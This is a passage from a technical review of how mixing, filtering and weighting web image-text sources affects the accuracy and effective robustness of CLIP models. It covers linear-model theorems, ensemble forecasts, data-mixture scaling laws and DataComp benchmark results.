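Suppose a fraction λ of the training examples comes from source A, with mean θ_A, and the rest from source B, with mean θ_B. The average of all the products yx then scatters around

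θ_mix = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

In the slope formula, the length of θ cancels, so a source's slope is a constant times ⟨θ₂, θ⟩/⟨θ₁, θ⟩. The constant depends only on the tests. Inserting θ_mix and rearranging gives

slope_mix = (w_A · slope_A + w_B · slope_B) / (w_A + w_B)

with w_A = λ⟨θ₁, θ_A⟩ and w_B = (1 − λ)⟨θ₁, θ_B⟩. The mixture's slope is a weighted average of the two sources' slopes, so it cannot lie outside them, which is Theorem 2. Average speed works the same way. If someone drives one leg of a trip at 40 km/h and another at 80, the speed for the whole trip lies between these, and each leg counts in proportion to the time it took. Here each source counts in proportion to its share of the data times its alignment with the reference test.

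For example, suppose the two tests are equally noisy and point in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A source's first coordinate is then its alignment with the reference test, and its second is its alignment with the shifted test. Source A has mean (0.8, 0.6) and slope 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Source B has mean (0.96, 0.28) and slope 0.29. An equal mixture of the two has mean (0.88, 0.44) and slope 0.50. This is slightly below 0.52, the midpoint of the two slopes, because B is better aligned with the reference test and therefore has 55% of the weight.

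The weights can differ much more than this. If a source has an alignment of only 0.1 with the reference test and makes up half of a mixture with source A, it gets one ninth of the weight. In the model, a source's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the line unless we also know how much the source resembles ImageNet.

The formula does not depend on the size of the mixture, which fits the finding that mixtures of 15 and 30 million pairs from YFCC and LAION fall on the same line. Changing λ moves the slope steadily from one source's value to the other's, as in the ratio experiments. The argument also extends to six sources, where the mixture's slope is a weighted average of the six individual slopes and so cannot be better than the best of them.

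The weights depend on θ₁ but not θ₂, so they are the same for every shifted test that shares a reference test. If a mixture's slope is 40% of the way from A's to B's on sketches, it must also be 40% of the way on any other such shift. Under the model, a mixture therefore cannot beat both sources on average across these shifts, because that would require different weights for different shifts. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the figures needed to check this prediction.

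Nguyen and colleagues prove the theorem differently, by showing that the derivative of the slope with respect to λ never changes sign. Both proofs need a condition missing from the theorem's statement, that each source has positive alignment with the reference test. Otherwise a weight can be negative, and the mixture's slope can fall outside the range of the sources' slopes. For example, mixing (0.8, 0.6) equally with (−0.6, 0.8) gives (0.1, 0.7), which has a slope of 7, whereas the sources' slopes are 0.75 and −1.33. The condition is harmless in practice, because a source that violates it produces classifiers that do worse than guessing on the reference test, and none of the six web sources comes close to that.

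### When a mixture is more accurate than both sources

Theorem 2 concerns the slope alone, and a mixture with an intermediate slope can still be the most accurate model on both tests. To see how, give each source some content that neither test rewards. The four coordinates below stand for the reference test's direction, the shifted test's direction, a peculiarity of A and a peculiarity of B:

A = (0.4, 0.3, 0.866, 0)

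B = (0.5, 0.2, 0, 0.843)

Both vectors have length 1. Let ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 3 for the tests and ρ = 1 for training. The table gives accuracies from the direct calculation for scarce data (0.1 examples per dimension) and unlimited data. All three models train on the same total number of examples.

| Training data | Slope | Reference, scarce data | Shifted, scarce data | Reference, unlimited data | Shifted, unlimited data |
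|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 88.5 | 81.6 |
| B | 0.40 | 67.4 | 57.2 | 93.3 | 72.6 |
| Equal mixture | 0.56 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 95.6 | 82.8 |

With unlimited data, the mixture outperforms both sources on both tests. Averaging preserves what the sources share but halves each peculiarity, since only one source has it. The mixture's mean, (0.45, 0.25, 0.433, 0.42), is shorter than A or B, but a larger share of its length lies in the two directions that matter.

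The same mixture is also less robust than A. At the mixture's reference accuracy of 95.6%, A's line predicts 89.9% on the shifted test, 7 points more than the mixture gets. But no classifier trained on A alone reaches that reference accuracy, because A's peculiarity limits it to 88.5% however much data is used. Choosing A for its effective robustness would therefore produce a less accurate model on both tests.

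When data is scarce, the mixture loses this advantage, and its accuracies fall between those of its sources. Random noise in θ̂ is then much larger than the peculiarities, so removing half of each peculiarity makes little difference. In this example, the mixture becomes more accurate than both sources at about one training example per dimension on the reference test and about five on the shifted test.

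The published accuracy formula describes only the scarce-data case. Applied everywhere, it would imply that a mixture of equally noisy sources can never be more accurate than the better source at the same total size. The direct calculation removes that restriction, so the model gives no general reason to expect mixing to lower accuracy. It predicts that mixing raises accuracy when data is plentiful and the sources have different irrelevant features, such as Flickr's long titles or the watermarks on stock photographs. The model has no captions, however, so it can't represent the long titles directly.

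### Filtering with a more robust model

The third theorem concerns a single source and a second, already trained classifier p whose slope is higher. Nguyen and colleagues assume that every model does better on the reference test than on the shifted one, so all slopes are below 1 and a higher slope means more robustness. They score each training example by ⟨yx, p⟩, which is large when p classifies the example correctly by a wide margin. The filter keeps each example with a probability that never falls as the score rises. One such filter discards every example below a fixed score.

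The proof splits each product yx into its component along p and the components perpendicular to p. If the noise is normally distributed and equally strong in all directions, these components are independent. A filter that looks only at the first leaves the average of the others unchanged. Along p, it favours large values and so raises the average. The mean of the filtered data is therefore

θ_filtered = θ_train + c·p

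for some positive number c. This has the same form as a mixture of the original source with a source that points along p, and by Theorem 2 its slope lies between theirs. Filtering pulls the data towards the model that does the filtering.

The size of the pull depends on how strict the filter is. In the two-dimensional example, source B has mean (0.96, 0.28) and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. We can filter it with a classifier that points along A, (0.8, 0.6). Before filtering, the slopes are 0.29 for B and 0.75 for A.

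| Examples kept | Slope after filtering |
|---|---|
| All | 0.29 |
| Those that A classifies correctly (83%) | 0.39 |
| Top half by score | 0.47 |
| Top tenth by score | 0.56 |

The theorem omits two drawbacks of strict filtering. It describes the average filtered classifier, which a real one approaches only with plenty of data, and a strict filter leaves fewer examples to average. The higher slope can also come partly from a drop in reference accuracy. With unlimited data and ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 1, filtering B down to its top tenth raises shifted accuracy from 61.0% to 68.8% but lowers reference accuracy from 83.1% to 80.8%.

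The theorem requires the filtering model p to be more robust than the unfiltered data. If p has a lower slope, the same proof shows that filtering makes the data worse. Nguyen and colleagues offer the theorem as a possible explanation for the success of LAION's CLIP-based filter, but they note that nobody had shown that OpenAI's model has a steeper line than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl. The filter must also be selective, because one that keeps every example with the same probability belongs to the family in the theorem but leaves the data distribution unchanged.

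In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) study a separate question, whether to filter for accuracy, using another linear classifier. In their model, an imperfect source labels the training examples, and an imperfect judge decides which ones to keep. They derive the exact test error as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together. In simulations, they compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random subset, for small and large datasets and for accurate and inaccurate labels. Training on everything gave the lowest error except when data was abundant and the labels were accurate, in which case discarding most of the data helped.

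Dohmatob and colleagues also prove which examples to keep when the fraction kept is fixed and data is plentiful. If the judge is excellent, keeping the hard examples near the boundary between the classes gives the lowest error when labels are accurate, while keeping the easy examples is best when labels are poor. The filter in Theorem 3 keeps easy examples even though every label in that model is correct. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models generate their data differently, but the mismatch is a reason not to read Theorem 3 as advice for maximising accuracy.

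### Mismatched captions

LAION's filter also removes images whose text is unrelated to them, which Theorem 3 does not model. In *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pareek, Oh and Du (2025) study this case with linear image and text encoders and a simplified contrastive loss. A fraction η of their image-text pairs share an underlying concept, and the rest combine unrelated concepts. They measure how far the learned encoders are from the directions that carry the shared concepts.

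Without filtering, the error is proportional to 1/(η√n). If only a quarter of the pairs match, the error is four times as large as with clean data, and making up for that takes sixteen times as many pairs. To filter the data, Pareek and colleagues train a teacher on half of it, use the teacher to score the other half, and train a new model on the pairs that score above a cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the error is at most proportional to 1/√(ηn), so if a quarter of the pairs match, this bound is only twice as large as with clean data. Training on only the matching pairs, if they were known, would give the same rate.

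When η is small, the bound no longer depends on η. Some mismatched pairs happen to combine similar concepts, and the teacher gives these high scores. Training on them is useful even though the text did not originally belong to the image. The result needs a number of pairs that grows as 1/η², though, and the constant is larger in this regime. The teacher also has to learn something from the unfiltered data first.

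These results describe how quickly a model learns and don't include a test under distribution shift. Combined with Theorem 3, they suggest that a CLIP-based filter may both remove mismatched pairs, which moves a model along its line, and favour examples that suit the filtering model, which may change the line. An increase in accuracy after filtering is not enough to tell which of these happened.

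### Noise and labels

The cancellation behind Theorem 1 relies on noise of equal strength in every direction. If the noise has a covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the score is √(θ̂ᵀΣθ̂), which depends on the direction of θ̂ as well as its length. Unless the two tests have covariances of the same shape, more training data changes the two standard deviations by different factors, and n no longer cancels. Miller and colleagues checked a related prediction on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the test images. Original and shifted accuracy were weakly correlated when the noise was equally strong in all directions, and substantially more strongly correlated when it had the same covariance as the images.

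*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows, in theory and experiments, that label noise combined with nuisance features can also break the linear trend, and can even make models with higher reference accuracy do worse on the shifted test. Web captions are noisy, yet the CLIP models from all six sources follow clear lines, so either the noise is not the harmful kind or its effect is too small to see at this scale. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) extends an exact linear relation for squared error to a broader class of linear models and to classification error, so the trend does not depend on the averaging classifier alone.

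### Two classes and a thousand

In the two-class model, every line passes through 50% on both axes, so its slope determines the whole line. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, guessing gives 0.1% accuracy, or −3.1 on the probit scale. If the lines of CLIP models met at the guessing rate, they would converge far below the 5% to 40% accuracy range that the experiments cover. Nguyen and colleagues say their theory agrees with the trends of models above roughly 10% on ImageNet, and they leave weaker models to future work. If the real lines do not meet at the guessing rate, their heights carry information that the theorems do not cover.

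A single direction also cannot describe a source when there are many classes. Reddit may have excellent pictures of cats and poor ones of tractors, and the plotted accuracy averages over both. An average of Φ-shaped curves is generally not Φ-shaped, so even if each pair of classes obeyed Theorem 1 exactly, the overall trend would be only approximately straight. The extensions suggested by Nguyen and colleagues include more classes and more complex classifiers.

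### Features and captions

The averaging classifier uses only the mean of each class. CLIP's contrastive training also compares different images of the same class with each other's captions, and this can change which features the model relies on. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) analyses a linear model of image-text training that includes this effect. In one of its examples, nearly all pictures of cows show them on grass. The cow is the feature that generalises, but cows vary a lot in appearance, while grass always looks much the same. Ordinary supervised training therefore relies more on the grass.

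Suppose the cow feature in their model has mean y and variance 1, and the grass feature matches the label in almost every training image but is unrelated to it in the test. Averaging y times the features gives both a weight of about 1. A contrastive model with linear encoders instead weights each feature by its covariance with the features in the captions. Classifying with prompts then gives a weight of about 2 to the cow feature and 1 to the grass feature, because the cow feature's variation adds to its weight.

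So two sources with identical class means could give different slopes in a contrastive model if objects appeared in more varied forms in one of them, and the theorems about averaging would not account for this difference. The effect depends on captions that mention the variation, and Xue and colleagues find no gain in robustness when the captions are only class labels. They conclude that the loss and rich captions both contribute to CLIP's robustness, whereas Fang and colleagues found little effect of either in their experiments. Measurements on real images are better evidence of how much a mechanism contributes on real data than a proof that it can operate.

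### Models that treat each source separately

Dilution is unavoidable for a linear classifier because the average of the training data determines its single direction. Training on a mixture therefore gives the average of the classifiers trained on each source, weighted by each source's share of the mixture. A deep network can instead detect that a picture is a drawing and apply what it learned from drawings.

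Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, state when the averaging picture remains true for a model flexible enough to represent the best possible predictor. For squared error or cross-entropy, the best predictor for a mixture is the average of the sources' best predictors, weighted by their shares, provided that the sources contain the same inputs in the same proportions and differ only in the answers. Web image sources violate this condition, since they differ above all in their images. The ideal weights then vary from image to image:

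f_mix(x) = [λ p_A(x) f_A(x) + (1 − λ) p_B(x) f_B(x)] / [λ p_A(x) + (1 − λ) p_B(x)]

Here p_A(x) is how common an image like x is in source A, and f_A(x) is the best prediction for it based on that source. If drawings of a certain kind are ten times as common in LAION as in YFCC, the ideal predictor for an equal mixture gives the LAION-based prediction a weight of 10/11 on those drawings. It gives the YFCC-based prediction more weight on snapshots, which are more common in YFCC.

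Such a model would keep most of the sketch accuracy gained from training on LAION, but its robustness could still look diluted on a plot. The Flickr photographs would raise its ImageNet accuracy, and a model with higher ImageNet accuracy is expected to have higher sketch accuracy too. An intermediate line could therefore come from a network that averages its sources or from one that keeps them separate. Distinguishing them would require comparing the accuracies themselves.

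Real CLIP models may learn both features that the sources share and separate features for each source, judging by the partly separate neurons that Kempf and colleagues found for doodles. The linear model's single vector θ can represent only the shared features. It is therefore an open empirical question whether the linear model's exact equivalence between training on a mixture and averaging separate classifiers also holds for CLIP.

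## Predicting a mixture before training on it

No single source is best on every shift, so a dataset builder may want a mixture even if it dilutes the best source's robustness. Six sources can form 57 combinations before anyone varies the proportions, and training CLIP on each would take far too much compute. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use models trained on the individual sources to predict how a mixture will perform. Nguyen and colleagues trained one model per source and averaged the models' predictions, a method called output mixing.

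### Averaging a YFCC model and a LAION model

A CLIP model's logit for a class is the similarity between the image and the class name, divided by the temperature. An ensemble averages the logits of several models and picks the class with the highest average. Suppose a YFCC model gives a sketch of a lemon a logit of 24 for banana and 22 for lemon, while a LAION model gives it 21 and 26 (invented numbers). The averages are 22.5 for banana and 24 for lemon, so the ensemble correctly picks lemon. This happens because the LAION model's logit is 5 higher for lemon, while the YFCC model's is only 2 higher for banana.

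Nguyen and colleagues combined a YFCC model and a LAION model from the same epoch of training in a weighted-average ensemble, varying each model's weight from 0 to 1. On all four distribution shifts, the equally weighted ensemble's accuracies fell on the line of a single CLIP model trained on equal numbers of pairs from both sources.

The ensemble had to cross the equal mixture's line at some weighting. With all the weight on one model, the ensemble is that model, so shifting the weight from the YFCC model to the LAION model must move it from YFCC's line to LAION's, through every line in between. The experiment shows that it reaches the equal mixture's line when the two weights are equal.

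### Larger combinations

The method also works when one of the models was trained on a mixture. Nguyen and colleagues trained one model on 5 million pairs from YFCC plus 5 million from LAION, and another on 5 million pairs from CC-12M. The ensemble of the two followed the line of a model trained on all 15 million pairs. They got the same result with 3 million pairs per source when they combined a model trained on YFCC and CC-12M with one trained on Shutterstock or RedCaps. An ensemble of six models, each trained on 2.7 million pairs from one source, also matched the line of the six-source mixture.

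The ensembles use equal weights, so CC-12M has half the influence in the first of them although it supplies only a third of the pairs in the mixture. The plots may be too coarse to show any resulting error. LAION and CC-12M have similar lines, so the main difference is that YFCC has a quarter of the influence in the ensemble but supplies a third of the pairs in the mixture. It is unclear which weights best predict a mixture with unequal proportions.

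The match between ensembles and models trained on a mixture also holds without text. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, two sets of small labelled images, equally weighted ensembles of ordinary classifiers fell on the same line as classifiers trained on an equal mixture. In all these experiments, the evidence is agreement between plotted lines, with no numerical prediction error.

### Choosing sources with ensembles

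Nguyen and colleagues recommend ensembles as a way to search for a good mixture. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train one model on each candidate source with the same network and settings, and save it at several epochs.
2. Run every saved model on the reference test set and the shifted test sets, and store the logits.
3. For each combination of sources, average the logits of models from the same epoch.
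4. Plot the ensembles' accuracies on the probit scale and fit a line for each combination.
5. Choose the combination with the best line for the shifts that matter, and train a single model on it.

The compute saved grows quickly with the number of sources. If every source contributes the same number of pairs, training a model on each of the 57 combinations takes as much compute as 186 single-source runs. The ensembles require only six such runs, and averaging stored logits takes almost no compute. Adding a seventh source would require one more run for the ensembles.

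The forecast predicts the mixture's line but not where the trained model will fall on it. Suppose an ensemble gets 30% on ImageNet and 15.3% on a shifted set, and its line lies 0.5 below the diagonal on the probit scale. If a single model trained on the mixture reaches 36% on ImageNet, the line predicts 19.5% on the shifted set. But the 36% can't be predicted from the ensemble's accuracy, which can be higher or lower than the single model's because each member learned from only part of the data and averaging may cancel some of their errors.

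Someone could also use the ensemble as the final classifier, but it would have the mixture's diluted robustness and require running several networks on every image.

### Why the match is exact only in the linear model

In the two-class linear model, a classifier trained on a mixture is the weighted average of the classifiers trained on each source, so its score for any image is the same weighted average of their scores. An ensemble whose weights match the sources' shares of the data therefore gives the same answer as the jointly trained classifier for every image. Both have the same accuracy and slope, and Theorem 2 applies to both.

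CLIP does not meet these conditions. Its outputs are not proportional to its parameters, and its training changes those parameters step by step instead of averaging over examples. In a mixed batch, the model also compares images with captions from the other source, which never happens in separate training. Each model learns its own temperature, so weighting the models equally may not give them equal influence.

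The match between lines is thus an empirical finding, and it is weaker than the equality in the linear model because two classifiers can have the same accuracy but classify different images correctly. Averaging logits gives more influence to whichever model's logits favor one class more strongly on a given image, as in the lemon example. This may help a fixed average approximate a single network that handles drawings and photographs partly separately.

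### Averaging the networks themselves

In the linear model, averaging parameters gives the same result as averaging outputs. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (Na, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether averaged parameters can also predict how a data mixture affects language models. Unlike an ensemble, a model merged by averaging parameters is a single network of the usual size.

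They first trained a model with 130 million parameters on 42 billion tokens (word pieces) from books and Wikipedia. They then trained copies of it, each for a billion tokens on one part of a collection of academic papers or of Wikipedia. To predict the result of training on two or three parts together, they averaged the parameters of the corresponding copies. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). The table shows how strongly two kinds of prediction correlate with the perplexity of models actually trained on the mixtures, measured on nine text collections outside the training parts.

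| Mixtures | Perplexity of the merged model | Average perplexity of the separate models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs of academic parts | 0.961 | 0.819 |
| 20 pairs of Wikipedia parts | 0.993 | 0.942 |
| 50 triples of academic parts | 0.951 | 0.799 |

A high correlation means that merged models can rank mixtures well, even if their perplexities differ from those of the jointly trained models. Merging also takes less compute. Evaluating all 231 pairs of 22 academic fields would take about 640 GPU-hours with merging, compared with 2,688 with a separate training run for each pair.

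The averaging method mattered when the fields differed in size. Averaging one model per field gave a correlation of only 0.790. Na and colleagues then divided the fields into units of similar size, trained a model on each unit, and averaged first within fields and then across them, which raised the correlation to 0.984. For mixtures of academic papers and Wikipedia, however, averaging all units at once worked better (0.989 against 0.807). Na and colleagues offer a rule for choosing between the two methods, but they derived it from the same experiments, so it needs testing on new mixtures.

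Merging probably suits the six CLIP models less well. Networks trained from scratch can use different neurons for the same task, and averaging their parameters then mixes unrelated functions. Na and colleagues merged only models that started from the same partly trained network, and they leave open how much shared training is necessary. They also did not test whether merging can predict the results of mixing the same sources in different proportions.

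### Weights that depend on the task

An ensemble used only to predict a mixture's performance should imitate the mixture, including its diluted robustness. An ensemble used as the finished classifier would do better to give the most suitable model more weight. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *MoDE* with CLIP models trained on different groups of captions. They used a language model to turn captions into vectors, sorted these into 1,024 small clusters, and combined the clusters into two or four large groups. They then took a CLIP model that had completed 27 of 32 epochs on all the data and trained a separate copy, called an expert, on each group.

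For a given classification task, the weight of expert c is proportional to

exp( Σₗ Σₛ exp(−‖eₗ − eₛ‖²/λ) )

Here l runs over the task's class names and s over the small clusters assigned to the expert. The vectors eₗ and eₛ represent a class name and a cluster centre, and λ controls how quickly influence falls with distance. An expert whose training captions were often about dogs therefore gets more weight on a task with many dog breeds.

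The table compares four experts with a single model. All five were trained on data from a pool of 2.5 billion pairs and use the same type of image encoder.

| Test set | Single model | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 65.0 | 67.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 62.8 |

The experts improve accuracy on every test, but the gains on the shifted sets are at most slightly larger than the gain on ImageNet. The experts may therefore have moved the model up its line of shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy without raising the line much.

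Using several networks does not by itself explain the improvement. With a smaller encoder, the single model averaged 59.8% over 26 tasks. Averaging two models gave 60.0%, whether they were trained on the same data or on random halves. Two experts trained on caption clusters reached 61.2%.

The weighting is poorly suited to distribution shifts because it depends on class names, not images. ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch have the same 1,000 classes, so each expert gets the same weight on photographs as on sketches. Ma and colleagues also tried clustering images and choosing weights for each test image. Trained on the smaller pool of 400 million pairs, two such experts scored 65.2% on ImageNet, slightly below the single model's 65.5%, while experts based on captions scored 66.1%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the image vectors contained too much low-level detail. That detail might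 help separate sketches from photographs, but the comparison covers only ImageNet and the average over 26 tasks.

Later work also uses clustering by meaning to make experts specialise. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports that a unified model outperformed the individual experts more clearly with eight experts, trained on 13.6 million images, than with four. The larger run also activated more experts at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of experts.

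### Formulas for the loss of a mixture

A more direct approach is to train small models on a few mixtures and fit a formula that predicts the loss for other proportions and larger models. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, propose

L = E + 1 / (Σᵢ Cᵢ hᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on a chosen target, such as held-out computer code, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. hᵢ is the share of source i in the mixture. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results of trial runs. The last two terms shrink as the model and the training set grow, and E is a floor on the loss that does not depend on size or proportions.

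In this additive version, the best proportions are the same at every scale. A second version, called the joint law, also lets A and B depend on the proportions, so the best mixture can change with the size of the model or the training set. They fitted both versions to small models and tested them on larger ones with new mixtures. The table gives the errors as percentages of the actual loss, averaged over the targets in each setting.

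| Models | Kinds of data | Largest model in the fit | Largest model predicted | Error, additive | Error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7 | 1.4 billion parameters | 7 billion | 1.39% | 1.30% |
| Image and text | 3 | 932 million | 8 billion | 0.62% | 0.58% |
| Vision | 4 | 531 million | 1.1 billion | 2.55% | 2.21% |

Individual errors with the additive version ranged from 0.31% on filtered web text to 6.19% on images with machine-written captions. Fitting requires trial runs with about 10 mixtures when there are three or four kinds of data, and about 20 when there are six or eight.

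An error of 1% may still be too large if good mixtures differ by less than that, so training on the recommended proportions is a more useful test. A language model with 7 billion parameters scored 56 on a group of benchmarks when trained on the mixture that the formula predicted to be best on average, and 53 when trained on equal proportions. Choosing the proportions for a small, high-quality dataset outside the training mixture raised the score to 58.

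Under the formula, a mixture's performance can fall outside the range of its sources. Suppose two sources have C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 1. If both exponents γ are 1, the second term of the formula is 0.5 for the first source and 1 for the second, and every mixture falls in between. If both exponents are 0.5, a mixture with 80% from the first source lowers the term to 0.447, which is better than either source alone. The fitted exponents therefore determine whether mixing improves the loss on a target.

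Even with perfect loss predictions, calculating effective robustness would require predictions for both the reference test set and the shifted one, and a way to convert loss into accuracy. Shukor and colleagues' method allows targets outside the training data, so one could fit one formula for ImageNet and another for sketches. In their vision experiments, they instead predict loss on the four kinds of image-caption data used for training, and their training objective differs from CLIP's.

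The two methods could complement each other. An ensemble predicts a mixture's line but not how far up that line the trained model will land. A formula fitted to ImageNet accuracy might predict that position.

### An explanation based on limited capacity

Shukor and colleagues' formula describes the results but doesn't explain why sources affect one another's loss. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive these interactions by assuming that sources share common skills but differ in rare ones, and that a model can learn only a limited number of skills.

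In the simplest version of their theory, a model that learns the xᵢ most common skills of source i has a loss of cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) on that source. Training divides the model's capacity between sources so that the average loss, weighted by each source's share of the data, is as low as possible. For example, if two sources have no skills in common, the same c, and exponents of 1, equal shares of the data give each source half the capacity. If one source's share drops to 20%, it still gets a third of the capacity, and its loss rises by half. The fuller version adds noise, which decreases as the model sees a skill more often. Accounting for this noise favours giving a larger share of the data to sources that are harder to learn.

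Dai and Zheng report that their formula has lower fitting errors than earlier ones, uses significantly fewer fitted constants, and predicts the best mixture well at larger scales. The formula assumes that sources share no rare skills, which is unrealistic, but in tests on synthetic data the error stayed low even when sources shared 40% of these skills.

Limited capacity is unlikely to be the main cause of dilution in CLIP, though it might contribute, since learning from Flickr photographs could leave less room for learning from drawings. Dilution also occurs in the two-class linear model, where the sources don't compete for capacity, and models of different sizes trained on the same data usually fall on the same line.

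### Whether any method beats uniform sampling

Despite these results, choosing proportions carefully may not be worth the effort. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, September 2026) studies how loss depends on the share of training examples with both an image and a text. It lists several methods for choosing mixtures, including that of Shukor and colleagues, and cites earlier work that found none of these methods consistently beats uniform sampling, which takes equal amounts from every source.

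The finding comes from *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which compared five existing methods and its own on six combinations of text sources, using language models with 160 million parameters. Each existing method could use up to ten extra training runs to find its proportions. The score was the average perplexity across the sources in the mixture.

| Method | Combinations on which it beat uniform sampling | Worst change in perplexity |
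|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 4 of 6 | +0.49 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 4 of 6 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | 6 of 6 | −0.20 |

Grid search tries a set of mixtures and picks the best, while Data Mixing Laws fits a formula to trial runs. The other four methods adjust the proportions during training. One of these, the new method Aioli, estimates how each source affects the loss on every other source, and it beat uniform sampling every time. The original finding therefore applies to the five older methods. It does not cover the later formula of Shukor and colleagues, which produced mixtures that did better than uniform ones in all three of their settings.

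The two papers also explain the failures differently. Ma and Narayanan attribute them to formulas that leave out interactions between sources. Chen and colleagues found that the usual formulas fit well, with an average R² of 0.991 for the kind used by Data Mixing Laws, but that the methods that adjust proportions during training often used inaccurate values for the formulas' constants. They suspected that ten runs were too few for the methods based on complete trial runs when there were many sources, which agrees with the later estimate of about 20 runs for six or eight sources.

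Short trial runs are riskier still. When the trial runs were limited to a combined length of half a full run, the mixture that Data Mixing Laws chose for seven sources gave a perplexity of 37.7, far worse than the 26.4 from uniform sampling. The method was least reliable when it used the least compute, although saving compute is the reason for using it.

The comparison also favoured uniform sampling because the score weighted every source in the mixture equally. Someone who mainly wants to recognise sketches has no such reason to train equally on Flickr, Reddit and Wikipedia. The results for language models therefore do not show that uniform sampling works well for a particular image shift.

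*MaD-Mix* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) avoids trial runs altogether. It compares the average vectors of different kinds of training data to choose proportions for models that answer questions about images, and gives more weight to data that aligns with a direction common to all the kinds. The calculation takes less than one GPU-hour, and training on the resulting mixture matched the performance of an expert-tuned mixture in 22% fewer steps. The same rule could be a poor guide to robustness, since it might reduce the share of a source that is useful mainly because its images look unlike the rest.

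## Larger benchmarks that add and filter sources

Nguyen and colleagues used at most about 30 million image-text pairs in their mixing experiments. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, built a benchmark that tests the same choices with up to 12.8 billion pairs. Participants in DataComp compete by choosing better training data for a fixed model and fixed training code, whereas most machine-learning contests fix the data and have participants improve the model.

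To build the pool, the researchers extracted about 88 billion image links with alt-text from Common Crawl pages archived between 2014 and 2022. They tried to download 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. They then removed unsafe material and near-duplicates of the test images, blurred the faces they could detect, and drew 12.8 billion image-text pairs at random. Smaller pools are random subsets of this one.

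| Scale | Pairs in the pool | Samples seen in training | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.8 million | 12.8 million | ViT-B/32 |
| Medium | 128 million | 128 million | ViT-B/32 |
| Large | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 |
| Xlarge | 12.8 billion | 12.8 billion | ViT-L/14 |

The encoders are vision transformers, listed from least to most capable. The number of samples seen includes repeats, so someone who keeps a tenth of the pool trains on each pair ten times. A run takes four hours on one GPU at the small scale and 81 hours on 512 GPUs at the xlarge scale.

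Gadre and colleagues evaluate every model on 38 zero-shot tests. Six of these are shifts from ImageNet, and they mostly report the average accuracy across those six. The average covers the four shifts used for the six sources plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, where accuracies may not follow the usual trends. It can also hide a gain on sketches if a loss on ObjectNet cancels it out.

In the benchmark's filtering track, participants select pairs from the pool. A second track lets them bring data from elsewhere. Gadre and colleagues used this track to train on several of the sources from the 2022 study.

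### Mixing sources under a fixed training budget

The table shows Gadre and colleagues' medium-scale results for five sources of 10 to 15 million pairs each. The last column, which they did not calculate, uses the published accuracies to roughly estimate each model's shifted accuracy if it scored 35% on ImageNet. The estimate assumes that every line has a slope of 0.88 on the probit scale, which is about the slope for models trained on random parts of the unfiltered pool at the large scale.

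| Training data | ImageNet | Average of shifts | Shifts at 35% on ImageNet (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-12M | 24.5 | 18.9 | 27.0 |
| LAION sample | 27.0 | 21.5 | 27.8 |
| RedCaps | 23.7 | 16.6 | 24.9 |
| Shutterstock sample | 22.9 | 19.1 | 28.8 |
| YFCC | 23.2 | 13.7 | 21.5 |
| CC-12M, LAION, RedCaps | 37.6 | 28.7 | 26.7 |
| CC-12M, LAION, Shutterstock | 34.2 | 27.8 | 28.4 |
| CC-12M, RedCaps, Shutterstock, YFCC | 36.0 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
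| All five | 37.1 | 28.5 | 26.8 |

Each mixture beats its best single source by 7 to 12 points on ImageNet and by 6 to 8 points on the shifts. But its effective robustness, shown in the last column, falls between that of its least and most robust sources, as expected from dilution.

The estimate depends on the assumed slope. If the true slope were below about 0.85, the mixture of CC-12M, LAION and Shutterstock would do slightly better than any of the three alone. The slopes probably also differ between sources, and one model per source is not enough to estimate them.

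Mixing improved accuracy so much because the single sources were too small for the training budget. Drawing 128 million samples from CC-12M alone uses each pair about 13 times, while drawing them from all five sources uses each pair about twice. At the small scale, where the budget covers roughly one pass through a single source, the advantage on ImageNet disappears. CC-12M alone reaches 9.9%, and the four mixtures reach between 9.1% and 9.7%.

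Nguyen and colleagues mostly compared training sets with equal numbers of pairs, so this benefit could not appear in their main comparisons. Their advice to favour the best source therefore applies best to someone who has more good data than compute. Someone with plenty of compute and only 15 million Shutterstock pairs should probably add other sources, even if this somewhat reduces effective robustness.

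### Adding outside sources to filtered web data

Most dataset builders start from a large web crawl and wonder whether smaller, more carefully collected sources are worth adding. Gadre and colleagues started with the 384 million pairs in the top 30% of the large pool by CLIP score. They added about 109 million pairs from CC-12M, YFCC, RedCaps and the Shutterstock photographs. They also tried repeating the added pairs to give them more weight.

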